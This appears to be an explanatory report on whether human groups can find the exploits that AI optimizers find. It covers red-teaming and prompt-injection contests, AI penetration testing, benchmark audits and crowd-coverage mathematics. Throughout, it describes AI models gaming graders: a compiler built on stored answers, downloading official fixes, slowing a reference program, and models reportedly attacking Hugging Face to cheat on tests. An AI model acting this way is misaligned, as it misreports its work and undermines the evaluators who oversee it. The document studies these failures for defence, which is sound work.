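# Can cooperating groups of people find the exploits that a strong AI optimizer finds?

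## What it means for a group to match an optimizer

Many AI systems learn by trial and error to score well on some measure, and some find ways of doing so that the people who set the measure did not intend. A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a software agent on those points and assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets every time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

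Those players were presumably trying to win the race, so their results don't show whether a group told to collect points by any means would have found the lagoon. This matters in practice because owners of software and AI models rely on staff teams, paid crowds and open competitions with prizes to look for weaknesses. Automated search now does the same kind of work. If people cannot find what it finds, their failure to find weaknesses is weak evidence that a system is sound.

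### Exploits, optimizers and reward hacking

An exploit is a working method for getting a result that a system's designers did not intend. The result can be points in a game, entry to a computer, or an action that an AI model should have refused. The narrower term "loophole" means a gap in rules or scoring, such as targets that reappear and give points again. An optimizer is an automated process that proposes attempts, scores them and uses the scores to make better attempts. Examples are the training that produced the boat agent and a program that rewrites attack text hundreds of times, building on the versions that came closest to working.

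Reward hacking means scoring highly on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour that includes the boat race, divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or an omission that lets the agent bypass the challenge. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy. For example, they think the scoring rule in the boat race would probably not have produced an agent that goes in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there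 had been no lagoon.

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, uses a stricter definition, under which an AI system hacks its reward only if pursuing a proxy reward within some range of behaviours makes it do worse at the true objective outside that range. For counting exploits, the looser definition seems more useful, since a searcher who finds a harmless exploit has still found one.

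The boat agent found its lagoon more or less by accident. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that current models often cheat in ways that look deliberate. Their written reasoning sometimes includes discussion of how to fool the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The optimizer that people now have to match can therefore be much more purposeful than the boat agent.

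### Groups, crowds and contests

A collective is any set of people whose findings are counted together, whether or not they talk to each other. The traditional form is a small red team, which attacks a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. Psychologists would call it an interacting group, because its members talk to each other. When one member mentions an odd error message and another recognises it, they may find an exploit that neither would have found alone.

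In a nominal group, people work separately and somebody pools the results afterwards. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of how to train AI models to rank the instructions they receive, contains an example. The researchers paid 127 remote workers across the United States to attack versions of a model. Each worker took on ten combinations of model and task, and most combinations went to 17 workers. For the purposes of this report, the 17 people attacking the same combination count as a group, even if they never learn who the others are.

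*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a prompt injection contest with a $40,000 prize pool. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email, web page or file so that an AI system reading it follows the attacker instead of its user. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They could switch between models and scenarios as they liked. Beginners competed alongside experts, and a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, so an average over all entrants describes very few of them.

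Groups that mix the interacting and nominal forms are common. In a mathematics competition that the research group Epoch AI ran at MIT, people worked in eight teams of four or five and could talk only to their teammates. The eight teams together were therefore a nominal group made up of interacting groups.

### Four meanings of "match"

Somebody who says that a group of people matched an optimizer can mean any of these:

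- Both succeeded on a given target, by whatever route.
- They had similar coverage, coverage being the share of all the exploits present in a system that a searcher finds.
- They found the same particular exploit. This matters when one exploit is much more dangerous than the rest, or when an owner wants to know whether people would have caught what the optimizer caught.
- They did one of these things at similar cost or speed.

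A collective can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. Ten security professionals, each with roughly ten hours of working time, and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, a version of a system named ARTEMIS, ranked second, ahead of nine of the ten people, on a score that weighs the severity and technical difficulty of each finding. By number of valid findings, the agent's 9 would have put it third, since two people had 13 each.

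Coverage gives the opposite impression. The ten people together found 49 different flaws, more than five times the agent's total. Most of the people found two of these flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Nobody knows how many flaws the network contained, so true coverage is unknown for both sides. This is normal outside a laboratory, and researchers can only compare one list against another.

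Whether ARTEMIS or the people did better varied by machine. ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose outdated encryption made modern web browsers refuse to load its page. The people gave up when the page wouldn't load, but the agent was working from a command line and set its tool to ignore the problem. Eight of the ten people found a way to run their own commands on a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a remote-control product. ARTEMIS also examined TinyPilot, but it missed that exploit and moved on after reporting some less serious misconfigurations.

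The second-placed version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour to run, about what a professional earns, and a weaker version that beat half of the people cost $18 an hour. The researchers paid each person a flat $2,000, or roughly $400 for each of the 49 flaws. Ten hours of the better ARTEMIS cost about $65 per valid flaw. The agent is far ahead by that measure, but ten times the money would not necessarily have bought ninety flaws, since further runs might well have found the same ones. Ten people and one run of each version are also too few to put much weight on the exact ranking.

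### The unit of counting

Even with a single meaning of "match", whether a group matches an optimizer can depend on what one counts. Suppose that 100 people each make ten tries at each of 10 targets, and that 200 of the 10,000 attempts work, or 2 percent. The most successful person breaks 6 targets, and other people break the 4 she missed, so the group breaks all 10. An optimizer that breaks 8 of the same targets does better than the most successful person but worse than the group as a whole.

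| Way of counting the people | People | Optimizer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 2% of attempts | 8 of 10 targets | Optimizer, by a wide margin |
| Best person | 6 of 10 targets | 8 of 10 targets | Optimizer |
| Any-member success | 10 of 10 targets | 8 of 10 targets | People |

All three verdicts come from the same data. The first row is a mistake because it compares a share of attempts with a share of targets. If the optimizer needed 200 tries for each target it broke, its success rate per attempt would be at most half a percent, a quarter of the crowd's rate. The last two rows compare like with like, and which of them is relevant depends on whether the system's owner expects one skilled attacker or a hundred assorted ones.

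The 2 percent average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across targets. If every attempt on every target had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would break a given target with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But the average is also 2 percent if one in five attempts succeed on one target and every attempt fails on the other nine, in which case the crowd breaks only one target in ten, however many attempts it makes.

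Real contests show the same sensitivity. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack works. In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5 percent against the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. But at least one attack succeeded in 35 percent of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of less than threefold. Someone who read only the per-attempt rates might think Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly safe, even though contestants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

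Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack methods fail for this reason. In one example, earlier researchers had reported 89 percent success for a new method and 31 percent for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the older one had only one. An attack with a 1 percent chance per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap may be weak evidence that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. When they reran part of the experiment with more randomness in a model's replies, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20 percent, except at the highest settings. But the rate of succeeding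 at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

Scoring a group of people against a model is also difficult on tasks other than attacks. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that in a mathematics competition at MIT, OpenAI's o4-mini, now long out of date, solved 22 percent of the problems. The average team solved 19 percent, and at least one of the eight teams solved 35 percent. Epoch AI thought the 35 percent figure too generous, since the teams had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one, and estimated that a fair human score for the competition was 20 to 30 percent.

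Human scores on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles also depend on whether they describe individuals or a group. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the average human score at 60 percent, although at least two people solved each task. A human score of 100 percent has also circulated. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* traces it to a pooled panel, and no individual seems to have reached it on the tasks that rank AI systems. For the successor test, the organisers changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Together with another scoring change, this raised scores by only half a percentage point, so the choice of unit does not always matter much, though one has to see the result both ways to know.

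Published comparisons of human and automated attacks on AI models use several of these units. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports success rates of 69.5 percent for automated approaches and 47.6 percent for manual ones, where each rate is a share of user-challenge pairs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), each of the 29 scenarios had at least one participant who succeeded. The best individual among those who tried every scenario succeeded in 75 percent of them, and an automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

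### What counts as one optimizer

That automated search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges that several independent runs would probably have helped considerably, because the search's results varied from run to run. The any-member rule credits a crowd with the result of its luckiest member. Applying it only to the people biases the comparison in their favor, just as comparing a thousand runs of a model with one professional would bias it toward the model.

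"The AI" in such a comparison may be one model that answers once, one training run, or many copies working at the same time. The agent at the end of a training run has a long history of failed attempts behind it, which nobody would count as separate players. The better version of ARTEMIS used five different models for its supervisor and ran up to eight subordinate agents in parallel, so the "single" competitor that finished second was arguably already a team. A comparison therefore has to state the number of copies, runs and attempts on the automated side as well as the number of people and attempts on the human side. In the invented example, the optimizer's score of 8 out of 10 does not show whether ten copies would break the two targets that one copy missed or all miss them for the same reason.

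## How an optimizer finds loopholes that auditors missed

Nobody told the boat agent to look for weaknesses in its scoring. It ended up in the lagoon because its training reinforced whatever happened to score well, and companies now train AI models on coding, research and office tasks with loops of the same kind. One round goes like this:

1. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ.
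2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a set of software tests, the points in a game or another AI model.
3. The training program compares the scores and picks out the attempts that did better than the others.
4. It adjusts the model so that the actions in those attempts become more likely and the actions in the worse attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes the next attempts, on the same task or on others.

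In a widely used version of the third step, the program takes an attempt's score, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a hard task 16 times. It fails honestly 15 times and once gets full marks by reading the answer in a file that somebody left behind. The successful attempt gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the adjustment pushes the model strongly towards reading the file. The formula doesn't depend on how an attempt earned its score. On an easy task that the model solves honestly every time, reading such a file would bring no advantage, because all 16 attempts would have the same score and so a weight of zero.

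An optimizer therefore learns to use a loophole if at least one attempt exploits it by chance and earns a higher reward than doing the task as intended. Nobody has to suspect the flaw exists, whereas an auditor reading the code has to imagine or recognise it.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what such a loop finds. Researchers at the company General Reasoning trained a model in 147 environments, working alone or as a team of up to nine copies. Each environment consists of tasks, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores the model's work. The training program compared attempts in groups of 16.

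The team audited the environments before training and kept auditing them during the run. Every one to three days, scripts searched the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team also rebuilt what the agents had submitted and checked what it did. The team confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it.

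The run led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, the stores that hold each environment's code. Many of these fixes had nothing to do with exploits: 49 repositories needed repairs for failures that killed sessions, and 34 had wrong grading or broken tasks. The flaws that let an agent earn reward improperly were these (the categories overlap):

| Flaw | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
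| Reference material reached the model | Feedback on a failed submission listed the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| A constant answer scored well | A graphics driver that rejects every program it receives | 16 |
| Delegation in tasks to build something from scratch | A server "written in Rust" that starts a server written in Python | 15 |
| The environment contained the solution | The project's version history included the later fix | 14 |
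| Poor reward design | Passive play earned as much as active play | 11 |
| Stored answers | A compiler that looks up the expected output | 2 |

The 60 environments are those in which the answer, the scoring guide or the names of hidden tests reached the model. The model didn't necessarily learn to exploit all of them.

The stored answers came from an environment in which agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C. The designers let agents read the test programs and use gcc, a standard C compiler, because the agents' own compilers needed it for the last steps. The designers foresaw that an agent might store the right outputs instead of compiling, so the grader also ran altered copies of the test programs. But the alterations only changed names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored each output under a fingerprint that ignored names, spacing and comments.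 Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the team tried deeper alterations, such as adding redundant parentheses, the table missed 98.6 percent of the programs. The team considers generating new test programs for each build the only complete fix.

Other exploits needed much less ingenuity. In the graphics environment, 93 percent of the visible test cases of one type expected failure. The top three scores were roughly twice the best honest score, and about 80 percent of each came from a driver that always reported failure. In another environment, an agent could get three quarters of the top honest score by printing "error" for every input, and nearly a quarter of the 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

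Closing one loophole often led agents to use another. OpenSWE is a collection of bugs from real software projects, and agents could find the official fixes in the projects' version histories. After the team removed the later history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team could not always cut off the network, because many tasks need it to install software, so it wrote rules for individual addresses instead. It then found that even a permitted package service could supply a later version of the project.

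*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in repairing published tests for AI agents. A patch could block the recorded exploit but leave the protected information reachable another way. So the team replayed the old exploit against each patch and also let agents make new attempts.

### Is the model the most thorough auditor?

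Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where "policy" means the model being trained. Their evidence is that many of the flaw types in the table were first discovered through the model's attempts rather than through code review.

That observation is meaningful, but it is weaker evidence than a contest between people and an optimizer would be. The paper doesn't report how many people reviewed the environments before training, how long they spent, or what they found. The order of events also favours the model, because it could only reveal flaws that the reviewers had left in place. A fair comparison would also count the flaws that reviewers removed and the model would never have used. In addition, some of the public environments were added only after the run had started.

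The model also did only part of an auditor's job, since it produced attempts and people and their scripts recognised some of them as exploits. Without the logs and people to read them, the compiler that scored 1,247 would have looked like a very good compiler. Much of the script-based search relied on signs people had thought of in advance. An unfamiliar exploit with a middling score might well have escaped both the scripts and the inspection of the top three sessions, so nobody knows what share of the exploits the audit caught.

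In two of the most striking cases, the designers had anticipated the exploit. Their defence against stored answers was too shallow. They had also built a sandbox to stop programs from calling outside help, but it had never switched on, and the grader had silently carried on without it. This came to light when a "Rust" server started a Python server. Someone reading the code would have seen a safeguard, and only running the system could show that it didn't work. It seems well supported, at least, that tens of thousands of attempts by a capable model test whether defences work in a way that reading code does not.

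The Chinese company Xiaomi ran an automated search for exploits before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that received examples of known exploits and looked for new ones in the company's environments. The agent found many that the team had not seen in earlier training, and it found more after each round of repairs. The team continued until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. Yet when Zarov and colleagues used the coding tasks that Xiaomi released, they found the finished implementation still present in 519 of 2,698. The released tasks may differ from the ones the hack agent had screened. If they are the same, the agent found no remaining exploit in an environment where about a fifth of the tasks contained the answer.

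### Why one loophole wins over another

A flaw in the grader affects the search only if the model does something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a small model that learned to solve math problems while another AI model judged its answers. Such judges are known to accept some worthless answers as correct, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The experiment covered 14 kinds of worthless answer and seven judges.

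Lyu and colleagues predicted the winner with a quantity that they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Each step had 256 responses. If the model writes one pattern in 2 percent of its responses and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. If the model writes another pattern in only 0.5 percent of its responses and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The optimizer should settle on the first pattern, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

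The experiment supported this. Worthless answers took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often came first in only 2. Exposure also predicted the timing, with a doubling of exposure roughly halving the number of steps before exploitation began.

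A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. Of two related judges, one was right about 98 percent of the time on ordinary answers but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The other was right about 93 percent of the time and was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted the single brace on 63 percent of problems, while the other accepted it on 13 percent.

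Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and seeded patterns, and in none of the 12 that used easy problems. The formula at the start of this section explains why difficulty matters. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group and gets about 2.6 times the weight it would get on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

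Models that are no longer in training show a similar pattern. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games and found that most models used them more as the games became harder. When models played ten word puzzles in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the planted answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Nothing adjusted the models between games, so memory alone can have some of the same effect as the optimizer's loop.

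Lyu and colleagues also tried blocking the pattern that had won a run, and another took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. In some runs, a pattern with low initial exposure eventually replaced the first winner, because the judge accepted the later pattern more often and the model still produced it occasionally.

### Exploits that a model never samples

However, the small model almost never wrote the worthless answers on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in its earlier training, at rates from 0.3 to 4 percent each. In three runs without planting, against the most vulnerable judge, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps, even though exploiting the judge's flaws would have earned high rewards.

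A behaviour that the model never produces has an exposure of zero, so reward can't reinforce it. Rare behaviours are also unlikely to be reinforced. One of these runs produced 76,800 responses, so a pattern with a probability of one in a million would have about a 7 percent chance of appearing at all. A single appearance would probably change little, since the patterns that took hold had first appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. A training run without exploits therefore doesn't show that the grader is sound, because the model may have produced the responses that would exploit it too rarely or not at all.

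*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. The grader divides the running time of a reference program by the running time of the model's program, so an agent can raise its score by slowing the reference down. One agent did this until the grader reported a 93,862-fold speedup. Agents that could read the grader's code found this trick twice, but agents that could not see the code never found it in 49 attempts. Zero out of 49 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, so a longer blind search might have succeeded. Still, the trick is easier to think of when you can see the formula, as a human reviewer normally can.

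The exploits an audit finds also depend on which model it uses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gave two Claude models the same instructions to pass the tests of 49 programming tasks without fixing the underlying bug. The older model, Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent over three runs and succeeded at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks. An audit with Sonnet 4 alone would have missed more than half of the exploitable tasks that Sonnet 5.5 found.

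Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, may make exploits more common. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. The model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

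A group of people may find exploits that the model's sampling misses. They can try things that the model would practically never try, and they can reason from the grader's code to an attack unlike any tried before. None of these experiments measures how often people would succeed.

### How much of the auditing was human

During 2026 several teams used AI models to audit the benchmarks that rank other AI models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, ran an automated auditor on ten of these benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and built exploits that earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. One exploit was a nine-line file that made every software test report success. The researchers had first read reports of past incidents and sorted the flaws into eight classes, which then guided the auditor's search. They call it impractical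 to audit every new benchmark by hand because new ones appear every month, but they did not test what human auditors would have found.

Zhong and colleagues told three models to cheat on 1,968 tasks, and at least one model succeeded on 323 of them, or 16 percent. Another model decided which successes were cheats, and people who checked the first 49 affected environments found no false alarms. Thaman read 100 runs and disagreed with the automatic labels on three. These checks show whether the reported exploits are real, but they can't reveal exploits that every model missed.

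An optimizer's apparent exploits are often not real if nobody has checked them, because a program may pass the tests by working correctly. When Rajan hid the correct fix from the attacking model, 28 of its 91 apparently successful exploits turned out to be the correct fix.

Only one of the audits compares AI directly with human experts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an AI auditor exactly matched 83.3 percent of the problems that experts had found in a set of biology tasks. It also caught defects that earlier human reviewers had missed, and a full audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. But these were faults of every kind, including tests that reject correct work, so the match rate doesn't show how well either side finds exploits. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 168 benchmarks, claims that human annotation cannot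 reliably catch such flaws. Its expert reviewers validated the precision of the AI's findings, which doesn't show what human annotators would miss.

Luo and colleagues had AI judges read 3,810 successful runs to see what the models had done. Two of the researchers labelled 39 of the runs and agreed with each other on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit was 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Conditions, including network access, were not the same for every model. If newer models do avoid exploiting loopholes, their runs will also reveal fewer of them, and a benchmark that still has loopholes could look sound.

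The only substantial measurement of human effort also comes from SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 professional engineers spent 404 hours overhauling the benchmark, or about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. The overhaul repaired or retired 480 tasks. AI audits flagged possible defects, and the engineers judged whether they were real. To check each rewritten instruction, a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone. One AI audit compared each task's instructions with its tests, and another examined failed attempts by strong agents. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some defects show only when a capable agent submits a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

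Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks. The model tried each task once without seeing the tests and once with the tests visible. It produced working exploits for 23 tasks, such as a security option that rejects only the two inputs in the tests. Another 35 tasks had passing solutions, but Rajan could not determine whether they were correct.

With two tries per task, the optimizer produced 23 exploits that Rajan reports on tasks that had already received 404 hours of expert work. No person confirmed these exploits, although each fails an extra test that the correct solution passes. The engineers who did the earlier work were repairing the tasks, not trying to cheat, and most of the defects they dealt with made the grader reject correct solutions rather than accept wrong ones. They had also decided not to write new tests, so they generally discarded a task when they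 learned that its tests were too weak. The comparison shows that careful human repair can leave many exploits in place, but not how many the same 23 engineers would have found in 404 hours if they had been told to cheat.

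## How much many separate searchers find between them

The number of exploits those 23 engineers would have found depends on how likely each was to find a given exploit and how often several would have found the same one. The simplest case is a nominal group whose members search independently, so one person's success or failure doesn't change anyone else's chances.

Suppose that each of n people finds a certain exploit with probability p. One person misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

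1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of finding the exploit, the probability that at least one person finds it is 64 percent with 20 people and 99.4 percent with 100. A contest with a hundred entrants is therefore almost certain to find an exploit that almost every individual would miss, even if the entrants never communicate and none of them is especially good.

If p is zero, however, the result is zero for any n, so a thousand people who all lack the necessary idea are no more likely to find the exploit than one of them. A very small p has much the same effect in practice. If p is one in 100,000, a group needs about 69,000 people to have an even chance of finding the exploit. The same formula applies to an optimizer's attempts.

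### Flaws of unequal difficulty

Most systems have many flaws, and some are much harder to find than others. To get the expected number that a group finds, one adds up the formula over all the flaws:

expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that one searcher finds flaw i. Dividing the sum by the total number of flaws gives the expected coverage.

In an invented system with 100 flaws, one searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding each of the 20 easiest, a 5 percent chance for each of the next 20, and chances of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 percent for each flaw in the remaining three groups of 20. The average chance per flaw is about 11 percent. The table compares this system with one in which every flaw has that average chance of being found.

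| Searchers | Found, unequal difficulty | Found, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 29 | 69 |
| 100 | 49 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 100 |

When some flaws are harder to find than others, ten times as many searchers find only about 20 more flaws, because each tenfold increase brings one more group of flaws within reach. Someone who knew only the average would greatly overestimate how many flaws a crowd can find.

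*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found this pattern in practice. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated additional machines by speeding up the recorded runs, treating twice the machines as doing the same work in half the time. This favors large searches, because it assumes that the machines share everything they learn without any overhead.

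Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities. A set that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes would take 512 machines less than a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities in the same amount of time. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines and then finds five critical bugs on 100 times as many. After the company fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer could expect to find at most five more in a month, even with 250 million machines.

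Their explanation uses the sum above. As the number of machines grows, each vulnerability goes from almost certainly undiscovered to almost certainly discovered, but the number of machines needed varies enormously between vulnerabilities. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites another experiment, lasting seven days, in which the amount of code a fuzzer reached also grew logarithmically.

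The pattern has exceptions. On one program, the fuzzer's progress jumped during a three-month run and then continued at a new rate, as if it had got past an obstacle. People can also work out why an attack failed and go straight to a better one, which these fuzzers mostly can't do. The exponential growth in effort seems most likely to apply to a crowd whose members all try roughly the same things, since they resemble a fuzzer running on more machines.

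### Searchers who miss the same things

People's searches are often not independent, because they take the same courses, use the same tools and try the same things first. Suppose 20 people have an average chance of 5 percent each of finding an exploit. If they search independently, the group's chance is 64 percent. If they all had the same training, and success depends only on whether it covered the necessary trick, they all succeed or all fail, so the group's chance is 5 percent, the same as one person's. But if one of them has specialist knowledge that makes the exploit obvious and the other 19 have no chance, the group is certain to find it, even though the average is still 5 percent.

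The damage from shared habits can be measured by the effective number of searchers, which is the number of independent people who would do as well as the actual group. Suppose everyone uses a scanning tool that hides half of all flaws, and each person has a 10 percent chance of finding any flaw it doesn't hide. The average chance is again 5 percent. Twenty such people have a 44 percent chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw, about the same as 11 independent people. A hundred have a 50 percent chance, about the same as 13 or 14 independent people, and recruiting more doesn't help.

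A real example is the old server that ARTEMIS broke into and that people's browsers refused to load. Lin and colleagues report that six of the ten professionals found a vulnerability in a newer server of the same type. If each had independently had a 60 percent chance of finding the old server's vulnerability, all ten would have missed it about once in 10,000 times. All ten did miss it, and another ten people with the same browsers would probably have missed it too.

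People who use the same AI model may also end up searching in the same places. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied 40 people doing penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Half of them had access to the same AI agent. Thirteen of these 20 people got into the internal part of the test network, 12 of them through the same entry point. Two people without AI got in through a gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. Even so, the 20 people with AI found 104 distinct flaws between them, compared with 62 for the 20 without, so the improvement in what each person could find outweighed any loss of variety.

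### Are all bugs shallow?

The best-known optimistic claim about large groups of searchers comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *Release Early, Release Often*, part of his essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, he wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the longer version, if a project has enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be pinned down quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone, though not necessarily to the person who pinned down the problem.

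Raymond's argument depends on variety among the searchers. He thought each newcomer brings slightly different tools and a different way of looking at the program, which makes it more likely that somebody's approach fits the bug. This is like the group of 20 in which one person has the right specialist knowledge. He also expected variety to limit duplicated work, and wrote that duplication almost never seemed to be a problem in Linux.

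His main evidence was that Linux, despite its complexity and many contributors, had not collapsed under accumulated undiscovered bugs. That is decent evidence about bugs that disrupt ordinary use, because users run into those without looking for them. It is much weaker evidence about exploits, because a program with a security flaw can work perfectly for everyone who isn't attacking it.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, is a well-known counterexample. The code didn't check a length stated by the other side of a connection, so an attacker could ask for more data than existed and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and many large websites used it. The flaw became public only in April 2014, after an engineer at Google and a team at the security company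 Codenomicon found it separately.

Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, so at least the word "quickly" was wrong in this case. A defender of Linus's Law can reply that there weren't enough eyeballs, because very few people were reading that code with security in mind. In that case, n in the formula is the number of people actually searching, which doesn't rise just because a project publishes its code. This reply is probably right, but it makes the law almost impossible to refute, since any long-lived bug can then count as evidence that too few people were looking. It also leaves open whether "enough" means a hundred people or a hundred million.

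In May 2026, Linus Torvalds complained that AI-found bug reports had made Linux's security mailing list almost unmanageable, with "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). According to new Linux documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. More people are finding bugs than before, but they seem to have less of the variety that Raymond was counting on.

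### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

The ARTEMIS study, published in December 2025 by a team led from Stanford University, shows how much the findings of a real group of searchers overlapped. Lin and colleagues recruited its ten professionals through referrals and security communities, and asked each to work at least ten hours during four days of access. The target was a university's existing computer science network, with no planted flaws. It had 12 subnets, five of them reachable only through a private connection. The people and the AI agents both started with an ordinary student's access.

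Each valid finding earned points for severity, with 8 for a critical flaw and 5, 3, 2 or 1 for lower grades. The researchers also rated the technical difficulty of detecting and exploiting the flaw, each from 1 to 10, and added both ratings to the score. If the entrant had confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation rating instead of adding it. A critical flaw with ratings of 4 and 4 was worth 16 points to someone who exploited it and 11.2 to someone who only confirmed it.

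Part of the ranking looked like this:

| Rank | Entrant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person 2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
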